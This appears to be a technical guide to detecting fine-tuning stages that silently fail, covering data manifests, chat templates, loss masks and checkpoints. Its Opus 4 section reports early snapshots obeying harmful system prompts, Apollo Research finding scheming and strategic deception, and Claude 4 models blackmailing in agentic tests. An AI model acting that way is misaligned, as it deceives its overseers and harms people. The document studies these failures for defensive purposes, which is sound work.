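# Silent no-op failures in alignment fine-tuning and how to catch them

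## How alignment fine-tuning works and how it can silently do nothing

Alignment fine-tuning is the training that shapes a language model's values, refusals, honesty or style after pretraining. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, so it learns to continue text. In an example from the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, a pretrained model asked for the capital of France may go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy. Fine-tuning turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and keeps to a certain style.

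Fine-tuning runs as a series of software jobs, and a job can finish without reporting an error yet fail to change the behaviour it was meant to change. A training stage that fails this way is a silent no-op. More loosely, the term also covers stages that apply only part of the training or train the wrong thing.

The number of stages has grown. Lambert's *Training Overview* describes the standard recipe from around the launch of ChatGPT as three steps, while the leading models of 2026 go through many rounds. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe, uses about a million example replies, then about a million comparisons between replies, then reinforcement learning on about ten thousand prompts. Each stage starts from the weights that the previous one saved. The RLHF Book observes that a later stage can make up for some noise in an earlier one. This is good for the model but makes a failed stage harder to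 notice.

### One conversation, from file to served model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example replies one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to decline requests for covert surveillance. In one example conversation, a user asks how to secretly read a partner's messages, and the assistant replies, "I can't help with that, but I can help you plan how to talk to them."

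The conversation is stored in a data file as a list of messages, each with a role: system (the developer's standing instructions), user or assistant. Because the model cannot read a list, a chat template, a fixed piece of markup code, turns the messages into one flat sequence. It puts a marker and the role before each message and another marker after it. A tokenizer then converts the sequence into numbers. When the model is in use, the same template ends with an open assistant turn, and the model writes until it produces the marker that ends a reply. Templates differ slightly between model families. Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, worked with the small model Qwen3-0.6B, whose template opens the final assistant turn with an empty reasoning block, which a developer can easily leave out.

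The next step is the loss mask, which marks the tokens that count in training. Developers normally mask the user's question, since they want the model to learn to answer such questions, not predict them. The software gives each masked token a special label (−100 by default, according to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation) and skips it. In longer conversations, some developers train on every assistant turn and others only on the last. The model learns nothing from predicting masked tokens, so a small error in the mask matters. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an account of the system Amazon uses to validate training runs, describes a mask for GLM-5.3-Flash that excluded the token ending a reply from training, so the model got no training in when to stop.

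The model now reads the sequence and assigns, at each position, a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how poorly it predicted the tokens that count:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_{t} m_t \,\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\sum_{t} m_t}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $m_t$ is 1 for an unmasked token and 0 for a masked one. The sums run over all the conversations in a batch. If the model gives "can't" a probability of 0.05, that token adds about 3.0 to the sum in the numerator, compared with about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9.

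The software uses the loss to compute the gradient, which is how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each trainable weight changed. The gradient's overall size, called the gradient norm, usually appears in the log beside the loss. A full batch seldom fits in a graphics processor's memory, so the software splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients. Tran and Dang, for instance, split each batch of 16 conversations into eight micro-batches of two. The loss must still be averaged over all the unmasked tokens in the full batch. If one micro-batch has 10 unmasked tokens with an average loss of 3 and another has 90 with an average of 1, the correct mean is 1.2, but averaging the two averages gives 2.0. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found this mistake in three training frameworks.

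Once the gradients for the whole batch have been computed, the optimizer changes each weight by a small amount, scaled by the learning rate. These changes are smaller than in pretraining. For example, the open model OLMo 2 was trained with a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. One pass through Tran and Dang's 168,574 training examples took 10,536 optimizer steps.

Many developers freeze the original weights and train an adapter, a small set of added matrices, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Tran and Dang's adapter held about ten million trainable numbers, 1.7% of the model, in a 40 MB file. Everything the model learned in fine-tuning is in that file. A server that loads the original weights but not the adapter will run without an error and serve the model as it was before fine-tuning.

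The job periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and often the optimizer's state. To deploy the model, someone exports a checkpoint to the format that a serving engine reads. The engine loads it, applies the chat template to a new user's question and generates a reply. Nobody finds out until then whether the assistant declines to help with the spying.

### Preference training and reinforcement learning

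Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. For the surveillance question, the rejected reply might be a list of spyware. The most prominent method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate model to score the replies. Lambert explains in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO compares the model being trained with a reference model, a frozen copy from the start of the stage. The margin is how strongly the trained model favours the chosen reply over the rejected one, minus how strongly the reference model does, multiplied by a setting called beta. The DPO loss falls as the margin grows. The margin can grow even while both replies become less probable, as long as the rejected reply's probability falls by a larger factor.

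In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and either a reward model trained to predict human preferences or an automatic checker scores each one. The update then makes replies that score above some baseline more likely. The difference between a reply's score and the baseline is called the advantage. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Lambert describes in *Lecture 4*, the model writes several replies to one prompt, and the baseline is the group's average score. Replies that score above the average have a positive advantage and become more likely, while those below it become less likely. Here too, developers usually keep a frozen reference model, which they use to penalize the model for drifting too far from its starting point.

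Both methods still depend on the template, the mask, the gradient and the saved file. They also rely on a judgement about which reply is better, and that judgement can be wrong or not be applied to the right tokens. Lambert's list of common silent bugs in reinforcement learning includes code that attaches the reward to the wrong position in the sequence.

### Three kinds of silent failure

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in PyTorch's compiler that stopped a model from updating if one iteration ran a forward pass without computing gradients.

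Sometimes a fine-tuning job applies only part of the training. Limozin and colleagues traced one such case to DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. Under certain memory-saving settings, DeepSpeed passed only the first micro-batch's gradients to the optimizer. With eight micro-batches per step, seven-eighths of the data would have no effect.

Sometimes fine-tuning teaches the model the wrong thing. Tran and Dang's software at first wrapped the training text in a generic chat template instead of the one Qwen3 had already been trained on, so it trained the model on answers in the wrong markup.

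How to classify a failure depends on which behaviour one is measuring. While developing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts. Most of the training still took place, but the model received almost no training in the behaviour that dataset was meant to teach. It therefore helps to name the intended behaviour before classifying the failure.

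### Why a falling loss proves little

Most developers look at the loss curve first. A steady fall is good evidence that gradients are reaching at least some weights and that the model in memory is changing. If no weights were changing, the loss would fluctuate around its starting value.

As Wen and colleagues point out, a falling training loss shows that the model is fitting the tokens it receives, but the data pipeline that could have produced the wrong tokens also supplies those used to compute the loss. The falling loss is therefore much weaker evidence that the model is changing in the intended way. Tran and Dang's run used the wrong chat layout and ended with a held-out loss 5.8% above that of the reference run, while every training metric looked healthy. Only a comparison with a second, independent implementation exposed the gap. Correcting the layout lowered the held-out loss by 0.15,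 roughly 500 times as much as fixing two arithmetic faults in the same code.

In alignment fine-tuning, averaging the loss over tokens can hide a failure to change the model's behavior. The example reply has about twenty tokens, but the decision to decline depends mostly on one of them, "can't". The others would fit into many polite replies. A model can noticeably lower its average loss by getting better at predicting those other tokens, with little change in how often it declines.

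Training loss can fall even when the model is badly damaged. Wen and colleagues found that one framework, when loading gpt-oss-20b, transposed a weight matrix in each of 32 "experts", the parallel sub-networks inside the model's layers. The matrices were square, so their shapes still matched and no error appeared. Training started from a loss of 17.08, compared with 1.48 when the model is loaded correctly. The loss then fell, and the run passed the team's checks for stable convergence. The high starting loss was the visible sign of the fault, but only someone who knew the expected value would have recognized it.

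Fine-tuning can also fail after the loss is logged. The training job computes the loss from weights in memory, so the loss curve doesn't show whether those weights were saved to the checkpoint, exported correctly and loaded onto the server.

A loss curve can also make working training look like a failure. In one of Tran and Dang's runs, the held-out loss stayed at its untrained value at every checkpoint because the evaluation code was running the model without its adapter.

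These failures are not rare, even outside hobby projects. Wen and colleagues report 61 problems from five recent models, of which 32 were silent, and at least 16 of those silent problems were in runs that had passed the convergence checks. Jiang and colleagues note that loss, accuracy and gradient norm are noisy measures of overall progress and were not designed to detect errors.

### A fault or a weak setting

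A stage can also run exactly as its developers specified and still do too little, because the learning rate was too low, the data too sparse or the run too short. This is not a silent no-op, but it can look identical from the outside. Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions to mathematics problems. With the DeepSpeed fault and the averaging mistake in place, the model averaged 48.3 across six benchmarks. In a separate experiment, they used correct code with another group's settings, including a learning rate ten times lower and a batch twice as large, and the average was also 48.3. Fixing the faults raised the first model's average to 54.0, and better settings raised the second's to 53.8. Five of the benchmarks test mathematics and the sixth, MMLU-Pro, covers science and general knowledge, but the mechanism is not specific to those subjects.

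The final score could not have distinguished the two cases. The gradient norm was a better clue, since it was much lower in the faulty run than in two sound implementations.

A weak fine-tuning stage and a faulty one need different remedies. A weak stage needs a higher learning rate, more data or more steps. Making these changes to a faulty stage may raise the score somewhat while leaving the fault in place for the next run, and in the meantime people draw the wrong conclusions about the model. For example, earlier research groups gave Llama-3.1-8B a simplified prompt because it seemed unable to follow the full one. After correctly implemented SFT, it followed the full prompt without trouble, which Limozin and colleagues take as a sign that undertrained SFT had been the problem.

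In one run that Wen and colleagues examined, the learning rate was low (5 × 10⁻⁶) and the software stored the weights in a coarse 16-bit number format. The loss looked normal, but 92% of the sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old value because the updates were too small for the format to register. A higher learning rate or a finer number format would have helped, but only the finer format removes the cause.

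According to *torchtest2* (2026), a paper on a tool that tests models before training, most real silent bugs are in the code around the model, such as the training loop, the data pipeline or the framework. The table goes through this code in the order it runs. Most of the checks take minutes, and several come from Wen and colleagues or from Tran and Dang.

| Link in the chain | What can break | First check |
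|---|---|---|
| Data | A dataset is missing or has the wrong share | Count the examples from each dataset that reached the trainer |
| Chat template and tokens | The training markup differs from the markup in use | Compare the tokens of a few records with the output of the official template |
| Loss mask | The mask hides reply tokens or the end-of-reply marker | Turn the unmasked tokens of a few records back into text and read them |
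| Preference labels and rewards | Chosen and rejected replies are swapped, or rewards land on the wrong tokens | Read a sample of pairs or scored replies by hand |
| Loss | The starting weights or the averaging are wrong | Compare the untrained model's loss with that of an independent implementation |
| Gradient | Some micro-batches contribute nothing | Compare the gradient norm with that of a sound run on the same settings |
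| Optimizer step | Updates vanish in rounding or miss some weights | Compare a sample of weights before and after one step |
| Checkpoint and export | A format conversion drops or alters weights | Export after one step at learning rate 0; the weights must equal the original ones |
| Served model | The server loads the original weights without the adapter | Run a probe set, a fixed list of prompts, on the original and the served model |

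## Confirming that the intended data entered the run

The best-documented case of missing fine-tuning data involves Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Anthropic discovered the omission by working backwards from the model's behaviour, and restoring the dataset was only part of the fix.

### The dataset missing from Claude Opus 4

Anthropic tested a series of checkpoints while Opus 4 was still in training. In the most concerning results, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), early checkpoints often complied with system prompts that asked for harmful behaviour, even in extreme cases. In one simulated setting, they acted as a shopping assistant for the dark web, placed orders for fentanyl and stolen identities, and tried at length to find weapons-grade nuclear material. In another, the system prompt made them the back end of a medical advice app that sold sham products,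 and they complied almost every time.

A test using only plain user requests could easily have missed this, because the model normally had a strong aversion to harmful uses and only a custom system prompt overrode it. Anthropic's tests included many such prompts, partly because it used an automated auditor, a second model that interviewed the model in training. Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a thread on X that the team let the auditor write the system prompt for the model being tested and simulate the results of that model's tool calls.

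Even then, the symptom was ambiguous because models that haven't finished fine-tuning are erratic, Bowman wrote, and anyone looking for bad behaviour in them will find "everything and nothing". But the snapshots were still ready to adopt an evil role after fairly substantial safety training. As this became clear, a colleague who worked on fine-tuning pointed out on Slack that the team seemed to have forgotten "sysprompt_harmful", the dataset it had prepared for exactly this problem. Bowman described the cause as "at least in part, a typo in a configuration file".

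Fortune's report that the problem was largely mitigated after Anthropic restored the dataset leaves out most of the repair. Anthropic did not think the omission was the sole cause, and it needed several types of changes to its alignment fine-tuning to fix the behaviour. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) adds that early test results influenced how much harmlessness training the company used and how far that training emphasized sensitivity to system prompts. On the medical app test, the released model returned to the much lower compliance of earlier Claude models. It still complied with harmful system prompts on rare occasions, generally when the tester also wrote the opening of its replies. Because Anthropic combined several remedies, this result doesn't show how much the dataset contributed.

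### What Apollo Research found

Before Anthropic fixed the problem, the outside evaluator Apollo Research tested an early snapshot for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers to reach a goal. The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and Apollo advised against deploying it, even internally. Anthropic attributed these findings "largely but not entirely" to the snapshot's deference to harmful system prompts, noting that most of Apollo's tests used a system prompt with instructions to pursue some goal at any cost.

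Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* partially checks that explanation in a later comparison, which ran the same tests on the released model. When the system prompt only stated a goal, or in one task gave none, the released model schemed about half as often as the early snapshot. When the prompt added that nothing else mattered, the overall rate did not change significantly, with scheming falling in four tasks and rising in three.

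If deference to forceful system prompts had been the main cause, the drop would probably have been largest where the prompt was most forceful. However, goals like Apollo's, such as promoting renewable energy, are harmless in themselves, so training against harmful system prompts might not affect them. Still, the comparison supports Anthropic's "not entirely" at least as well as its "largely". Apollo could not have spotted the missing dataset because it did not know how Anthropic had trained the model.

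### Rows that arrive without their system prompt

A dataset can also reach the trainer with every row present but the important part of each row missing. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes this happening during the development of SmolLM3, a small open model. Nearly two-thirds of the 96,555 examples in an early data mix came from two sets of conversations whose system messages gave the assistant a persona. A processing bug blanked the field holding those messages, so every example carried the default system prompt instead.

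The team noticed the fault only when they asked the model to adopt a persona, such as a pirate, and it ignored the request. The benchmark scores had looked fine, and fixing the bug did not change them, so those benchmarks could not distinguish a working run from a broken one. A count of rows per dataset would not have revealed the fault either, because no row was missing, but a count of rows with a custom system message would have been zero.

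Missing system prompts also caused a problem for Anthropic in pretraining. Opus 4's pretraining data included about 150,000 published transcripts from an earlier experiment on deceptive AI, without the system prompts that explained the experiment's fictional setting. An early snapshot sometimes invented the missing information and behaved as if a fictional chicken company had given it instructions. Anthropic largely removed this behaviour with another targeted dataset.

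### How 5,000 rows become twelve

Rows can disappear at several points between the file and the trainer. The pipeline in *Dataset Transformations*, part of the Allen Institute for AI's open training code, mixes datasets by weight, tokenizes and truncates conversations, filters them, and caches the result for later runs.

Suppose a developer has 595,000 general conversations and 5,000 safety conversations, and most of the safety conversations are refusals of about 20 tokens. Someone adds a filter that drops conversations with replies under 25 tokens, to remove junk such as "OK" and "Sure". The filter removes 1,190 general conversations and 4,988 safety conversations. The log shows a 99% pass rate overall, which looks healthy even though the filter removed 99.8% of the safety set.

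A wrong mixing weight can do the same. If the weight should be 1.0 (use every row) and someone types 0.001, five safety rows remain. Some mixers also build to a fixed total, so extra general rows fill the gap and the total doesn't change.

| Case | General rows | Safety rows | Total rows | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 595,000 | 5,000 | 600,000 | – |
| Filter on short replies | 593,810 | 12 | 593,822 | −1.0% |
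| Weight of 0.001 | 595,000 | 5 | 595,005 | −0.8% |
| Weight of 0.001, fixed total | 599,995 | 5 | 600,000 | 0% |

With 128 conversations per batch, the filtered run takes about 4,640 optimizer steps, and at most twelve of them include a safety row. Those few steps are very unlikely to teach the model much. In an exploratory effort during Opus 4's training, Anthropic added a few dozen reinforcement learning prompts aimed at specific behaviours and saw no appreciable change, even in those behaviours. Reinforcement learning differs from SFT, but twelve rows among nearly 600,000 is an even weaker intervention.

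Row counts can mislead even when nothing has gone wrong. If the general replies average 300 tokens, the full safety set makes up 0.8% of the rows but only 0.06% of the tokens that count in the loss. The SmolLM3 mix was similarly uneven, with 835 long reasoning examples making up about 1% of the rows and 11% of the tokens, and 2,260 everyday conversations making up 2.3% of the rows and 0.8% of the tokens. Hugging Face recommends balancing a mix by tokens. For short refusals, it makes sense to check both row and token shares, because the model learns mostly from one or two words.

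### The manifest

To catch these faults, a developer can write a manifest before the run. This short file lists every dataset the run should contain, along with its name, hash, expected number of rows, sampling weight, and expected number of supervised tokens (those that count in the loss). A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash.

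The manifest has to come from the training plan, with each dataset's entry written by whoever prepared the data. A manifest generated from the run's configuration file would not catch an error like Anthropic's, because the typo would leave the dataset out of both files and they would still match.

Existing software does part of this work. OLMo-core's *Data Mixing*, the documentation for Ai2's training library, describes a mixer that counts the tokens in each source, prints a summary of the final mix and stops with an error if a source is too small for its requested share. These checks cover only the datasets named in the configuration, so the mixer can't detect that one was left out. It also applies a mistyped weight as written.

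A developer should hash the tokenized output as well as the original files, because the SmolLM3 bug was in the code that processed those files. Ai2's *Verifying SFT tokenization is byte-identical to origin/main* requires this whenever someone changes the code that builds Ai2's SFT data. The programmer builds the data with the old and the new code and compares a hash of every output file, including the token sequences and the loss masks. A full build takes about eight hours, so the comparison starts with 50,000 examples, which take about eight minutes with each version of the code. Matching hashes prove only that the new build equals the old one, so the comparison can't catch an error that was already in the old build.

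### Counting what the model consumed

The manifest records only the intended data, so the trainer has to record what it actually used. The simplest method is to tag each row with the name of its dataset and keep the tag until the row enters the model. At every step, the trainer counts the rows and supervised tokens for each tag across all processors. Both counts are necessary because a row whose tokens are all masked adds to the row count but not to the supervised token count.

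Counts taken at the trainer reflect every upstream step, including the order in which the steps ran. The example in *Weighted dataset mixing*, a guide for the data-processing library Ray, preprocesses each source separately before mixing them. A filter that runs after mixing can change the shares that the weights were supposed to guarantee, but counts at the trainer will still show the actual shares.

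The run should stop if any dataset in the manifest remains at zero, and the alarm can go off early. If a dataset makes up a share $p$ of well-shuffled rows and each batch holds $B$ rows, the chance of seeing none of it in $n$ steps is roughly

$$P(\text{none}) \approx (1-p)^{nB}$$

For the planned safety set, $p$ is 5,000/600,000. With batches of 128, the chance of seeing no safety row in the first ten steps is about 2 in 100,000. An alarm at step ten would almost never be false, and it would stop the run after 0.2% of its length. If the trainer reads the datasets one after another, the alarm has to be set for shortly after the safety set is due to start.

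An alarm that fires only when a count is zero would not be enough for the filtered run, because one of the run's twelve safety rows will eventually appear and turn it off. The trainer should therefore also compare each dataset's count with the count expected from the manifest. A reasonable rule is to warn when the count is less than half or more than twice the expected number. The upper limit catches a weight mistyped too high or a dataset loaded several times.

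### Matching each behaviour to its data

A run can consume every row in its manifest and still have no data for a behaviour the developer wants. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests where they acted as agents. They concluded that a gap in the safety training was largely responsible. The vast majority of the alignment data was ordinary chat with no agentic tool use, which had been sufficient while people mainly used the models for chat. Nothing suggests that this training failed to run as planned, so it was not a silent no-op, and counting the consumed rows would not have revealed the gap.

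To find such gaps, the developer can list each intended behaviour beside the data meant to teach it and a prompt that tests it. For the example above, the list might begin like this:

| Intended behaviour | Data meant to teach it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Declines a user's request to spy on a partner | The 5,000 safety rows | Ask directly |
| Declines when the system prompt orders it to help | None | Ask under a custom system prompt |
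| Declines partway through a task with tools | None | Give it access to a phone backup and ask |

Opus 4's missing dataset would have belonged in the second row, because the data existed but the configuration left it out. The gap that Kutasov and colleagues describe corresponds to the third row, since hardly anyone had written the data.

An empty cell is a reason to run the test, but it doesn't prove that the behaviour will be absent, because training on one kind of data can carry over to another. A full cell doesn't prove much either. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well in scenarios very similar to the tests, and the rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the replies to explain the assistant's ethical reasoning brought the rate down to about 3%, and a larger, 85-million-token set of such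 replies brought it to about 1%. The team then got the same improvement from just 3 million tokens of chats in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma, with no tools and no AI in the dilemma.

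## Checking chat templates and loss masks

A row can reach the trainer complete and still teach the model nothing, or the wrong thing. The cause is often an error in the chat template or the loss mask, which rarely stops a run. Of the 61 problems that Wen and colleagues found, 12 were differences between the training tokens or masks and those of the official release, and 11 of those were silent. The model still trained on the rest of each conversation, so the loss fell as usual.

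### From tokens to labels

The trainer uses two lists of equal length, one of the tokens the model reads and one of labels, which are the tokens it should predict. The labels start as a copy of the tokens, and the software then replaces each label it should mask with −100, a number that no real token has. For example, *test sft trainer*, a unit test for Hugging Face's fine-tuning library TRL, checks that the tokens 1, 2 and 3 with a mask of 0, 1 and 1 produce the labels −100, 2 and 3.

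If the software has no way to locate the reply, it masks only the padding, the filler that brings short rows up to the length of the longest. The standard code that assembles batches does not distinguish between system, user and assistant messages, as the forum thread *Automatic -100 masking of the questions in Labels* explains. In TRL, the default depends on how the developer stored the data. According to Hugging Face, TRL trains on the reply alone if the dataset keeps each prompt and its reply in separate fields. If the dataset stores whole conversations as lists of messages, TRL trains on every token unless the developer turns on a setting for assistant-only loss.

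Software can find the assistant's tokens in a list of messages in two ways. The older way is to search for a marker string. Hugging Face's *Supervised Fine-tuning Trainer*, which documents an early version of TRL, describes this method. The developer supplies the text that comes before each reply, such as `### Assistant`. The software tokenizes this text, looks for the same tokens in the conversation and masks everything before them.

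The search can fail because the same text can produce different tokens depending on the text around it. Llama 2's tokenizer encodes the heading's three hash signs as one token (835) when the heading stands alone, but as two (2277 and 29937) when it follows a line break. The search then finds no match, even though the heading is in the text. The fix in the documentation is to tokenize the heading with a line break in front and then drop the extra tokens.

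The newer way is to put a pair of generation markers around the part of the chat template that produces the assistant's output. The markers add nothing to the text, but they let the tokenizer return a mask with a 1 for every token between them. Most templates that come with models lack these markers, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. TRL keeps patched templates for common model families and swaps them in automatically. For any other model, the developer has to patch the template.

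### One conversation, four masks

Suppose a user asks, "How do I bug her phone?" and the example reply is, "I can't help you do that." For simplicity, we count each word and punctuation mark as one token. The prompt then has 12 tokens: two that open the user's turn, seven for the question, one that ends the turn and two that open the assistant's turn. The reply has seven tokens plus one that ends it, which brings the total for the prompt and reply to 20.

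The correct mask supervises the eight tokens that make up the reply and the end token. The two tokens that open the assistant's turn stay masked because the template adds them at inference.

To calculate the loss that would appear in the log, suppose the untrained model's loss is 3.0 on "can't", 1.0 on each of the other six reply tokens and 0.2 on the end token, and it averages 2.0 over the prompt tokens.

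| Supervised tokens | Cause | Average loss | What the model learns from the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Correct mask | 1.15 | To decline, then stop |
| 0 | The search misses the marker, or truncation removes the reply | Undefined | Nothing |
| 7 | The mask leaves out the end token | 1.29 | To decline, but not when to stop |
| 20 | No mask | 1.66 | To decline and stop, and also to write the user's question |

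A developer who saw 1.15, 1.29 or 1.66 in a log would have no reason to suspect any of them.

Truncation can produce a count of zero even when the mask code is correct. By default, TRL cuts each row to 1,024 tokens and keeps the start. If the prompt has 1,024 tokens or more, the entire reply is lost. If the prompt has 1,017 tokens, the seven reply tokens fit and only the end token is lost. Rows with long system prompts or pages of tool output are the most likely to lose reply tokens, and safety training often needs such rows. A dataset of harmful system prompts like the one missing from Claude Opus 4 could pass every row-count check and still lose many of its replies to truncation.

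The seven-token case is the faulty GLM-5.3-Flash mask, which excluded the end token. Wen and colleagues do not report how a model trained with it behaved, and the effect probably depends on the starting model. A pretrained model that never learns to end its turn will tend to keep writing until it reaches the length limit, so it may decline to help and then write something else, possibly the user's next message. A released chat model has already been trained to end its turn and may keep doing so.

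Padding can also cause the end token to be left out of the loss. Many developers use the end token as padding, and TRL does so by default when a tokenizer has no padding token. If the code masks padding by token ID, it also masks every real end token. The older TRL documentation warns that a model trained this way may not learn to end its replies. Masking padding by position avoids this problem.

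Even after training with a correct mask, a model can keep generating past the end of its reply. In some pretrained Qwen models, the chat template ends each turn with a different token from the end token set in the tokenizer. Hugging Face tells developers to make the two match so that replies stop properly.

With the mask off, 12 of the 20 supervised tokens belong to the prompt. The model still learns from the reply, so the intended behaviour may well appear, but the reply contributes a smaller share of the training signal, and the model also learns to produce requests for phone taps. Longer prompts reduce that share further. With a 1,000-token prompt, the reply and its end token make up less than 1% of the supervised tokens. The loss curve may look better than usual, because the model quickly learns to predict the fixed markup in every conversation.

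Giving TRL a function that formats each conversation as plain text can accidentally turn the mask off. The forum thread *SFTTrainer loss function and formatting_func* explains that the trainer then receives one long text and can no longer separate the prompt from the answer. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, warns of a worse result for models that use tools. If they train on the tools' output, they learn to invent search results and web pages instead of calling the tools and reading the real ones.

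### How an empty mask appears in the log

The loss is an average over the supervised tokens, so a batch with no supervised tokens gives zero divided by zero, or NaN ("not a number"). Some code avoids this by always dividing by at least one, which makes the loss exactly 0. A developer who sees either value at the first step should suspect the mask.

The log may not show a NaN loss, however, because Hugging Face's trainer by default replaces NaN and infinite losses in the log with the average of the current logging interval. The curve looks normal if a few steps give NaN, but if they all do, there is nothing to average and the log can show a steady 0.

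Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, can produce a more convincing loss curve. TRL can add a small extra loss for these models to spread tokens evenly among the experts, and this term doesn't depend on the labels. If the code records the main loss as 0 for a batch whose labels are all masked, only the extra term remains, and it can fall as training goes on. Some weights would also change, but not because of the example replies.

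The fault is harder to spot when only some rows are empty. For example, a batch might have 16 rows of equal length, four of them empty, with an average loss of 2.0 on the other twelve. If the library averages over all the supervised tokens in the batch, the empty rows add nothing to the sum or the count, and the logged loss is 2.0. If it averages row by row and counts an empty row as 0, the logged loss is 1.5, so the fault makes the run look better. If it averages row by row without counting empty rows as 0, a single empty row makes the batch loss NaN.

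Averaging by micro-batch causes rare, scattered failures. Suppose 2% of the rows are empty and each step has eight micro-batches of two rows. Both rows are empty in about one of every 2,500 micro-batches, which affects about 32 steps in a run of 10,000. A developer could easily blame these failures on the hardware, or never see them because of the filter.

The worst case for alignment training is a batch that mixes datasets, where all the rows with no supervised tokens come from the same dataset. If the general conversations are intact but every long-prompt safety row has lost its reply, the loss looks normal while the model gets no safety training from those rows. Counting supervised tokens per dataset would reveal this.

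Libraries also differ in whether they stop the run when masking fails. Verma reports that the template for Qwen3.5 lacks generation markers, and that TRL's assistant-only setting then either raises an error or silently returns a mask of all zeros. TRL's documentation confirms that the setting needs the markers. The silent failure is harder to confirm, because current versions of TRL raise an error if an example has no assistant tokens. The forum thread *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True* quotes a TRL issue stating that the library does not support the setting for models that also read images, a group that includes Qwen3.5. A separate check blocks the setting for these models, so a Qwen3.5 run using that version would not have started.

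That protection is part of TRL's trainer. The underlying tokenizer can still return a mask of zeros when the markers are missing, so a custom training script that calls it directly needs its own check. Truncation can also remove all of a row's trained tokens, even if the mask was correct beforehand. The documentation for the older marker search describes an error when the search finds nothing, but some versions only printed a warning for each such row, left the row out of the loss and kept going. These warnings are easy to miss in a log with thousands of lines.

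### A correct mask on the wrong text

The loss mask can select the right reply even when the markup around it is wrong. The clearest measurement of this problem comes from one of Tran and Dang's two implementations, which used a generic chat layout. Fixing the layout changed the held-out loss by 0.15, while fixing the arithmetic faults changed it by 0.0003. The 0.15 difference means the model with the wrong layout gave the correct tokens about 14% less probability on average.

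The run's training metrics looked healthy because none of them depends on the official layout. A model can learn to predict replies in almost any consistent markup, so the loss falls even when the markup differs from the official one. The team's unit tests didn't catch the fault, and neither did comparing the untrained model's loss in the two implementations. The fault showed up when the team compared the tokens each implementation produced for the same record, and also when it compared the two loss curves.

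Tran and Dang caution that the 500-fold difference is a single observation from one small model and one random seed. They also reconstructed from their development notes which check had caught which fault. The loss on medical text doesn't measure how much the model's behaviour changed. In alignment training, a model may learn to decline requests after one kind of markup when the server uses another. Some of the behaviour will probably carry over, but the loss curve doesn't show how much.

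Small details of a template can cause the same problem. Qwen3's template puts an empty reasoning block only before the last assistant reply, and *Agentic RL* (2026) shows that the block disappears once another message follows that reply. In a training conversation with five replies, four therefore lack the block. When the model is used without reasoning, each new reply is the last one, so it has the block. A developer who trains on all five replies in one pass is mostly training on a layout that the model won't encounter when it answers. One solution is to split the conversation into five rows, each ending with the reply to train on.

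The correct number of supervised tokens can depend on the model and the library. For example, XTuner's *Chat Template Description* specifies that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS should be trained on only the last assistant message in a multi-turn conversation.

Another error comes from tokenizing in two steps. Some tokenizers add special tokens at the start and end of any text. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that chat templates should already include the special tokens they need, so a developer who applies the template and then tokenizes the result separately may duplicate them, which can hurt performance. An extra token at the start of the prompt does not change the supervised count of eight. Having the template function also tokenize the text avoids the problem.

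### Checking every row

The quickest check is to take some rows from a real training batch and decode only the tokens whose labels are not −100. For the example above, the output should be "I can't help you do that." followed by the end token. The decoder must print special tokens, because when they are hidden, as many developers do to make the text easier to read, the seven-token mask looks the same as the correct one.

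The sample should include rows from every dataset, especially the longest rows and those with system prompts, tool output or several replies. Even so, reading a sample will miss rare faults. If 2% of the rows are empty, a random sample of 20 has only a one-in-three chance of including an empty row.

The second check therefore runs on every row and stops the job if the number of supervised tokens is below a minimum. Verma recommends asserting that the mask and the token list have the same length, that at least one token is supervised, and that user messages, system messages and tool results are masked. A minimum of one catches an empty row but not a lost end token. A better minimum is the length of the tokenized reply plus one, with a small allowance because the same text can tokenize differently in context. A separate assertion should confirm that the end token is supervised. The check should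 also flag any row in which every token is supervised.

A loss mask can cover the right number of tokens and still be wrong. If the mask sits one position too early, it covers the last token that opens the assistant's turn and all seven tokens of the reply but misses the end token, so the count is still eight.

In the third check, Wen and colleagues pass each row through the framework's data pipeline, separately build a reference version from the official chat template and tokenizer, and accept the row only if every token and label matches. The check needs no GPU, and they used it to find most of the 12 template and mask problems before any training run. They apply it to general chat, long reasoning and questions about long documents because some faults appear only in certain forms of conversation.

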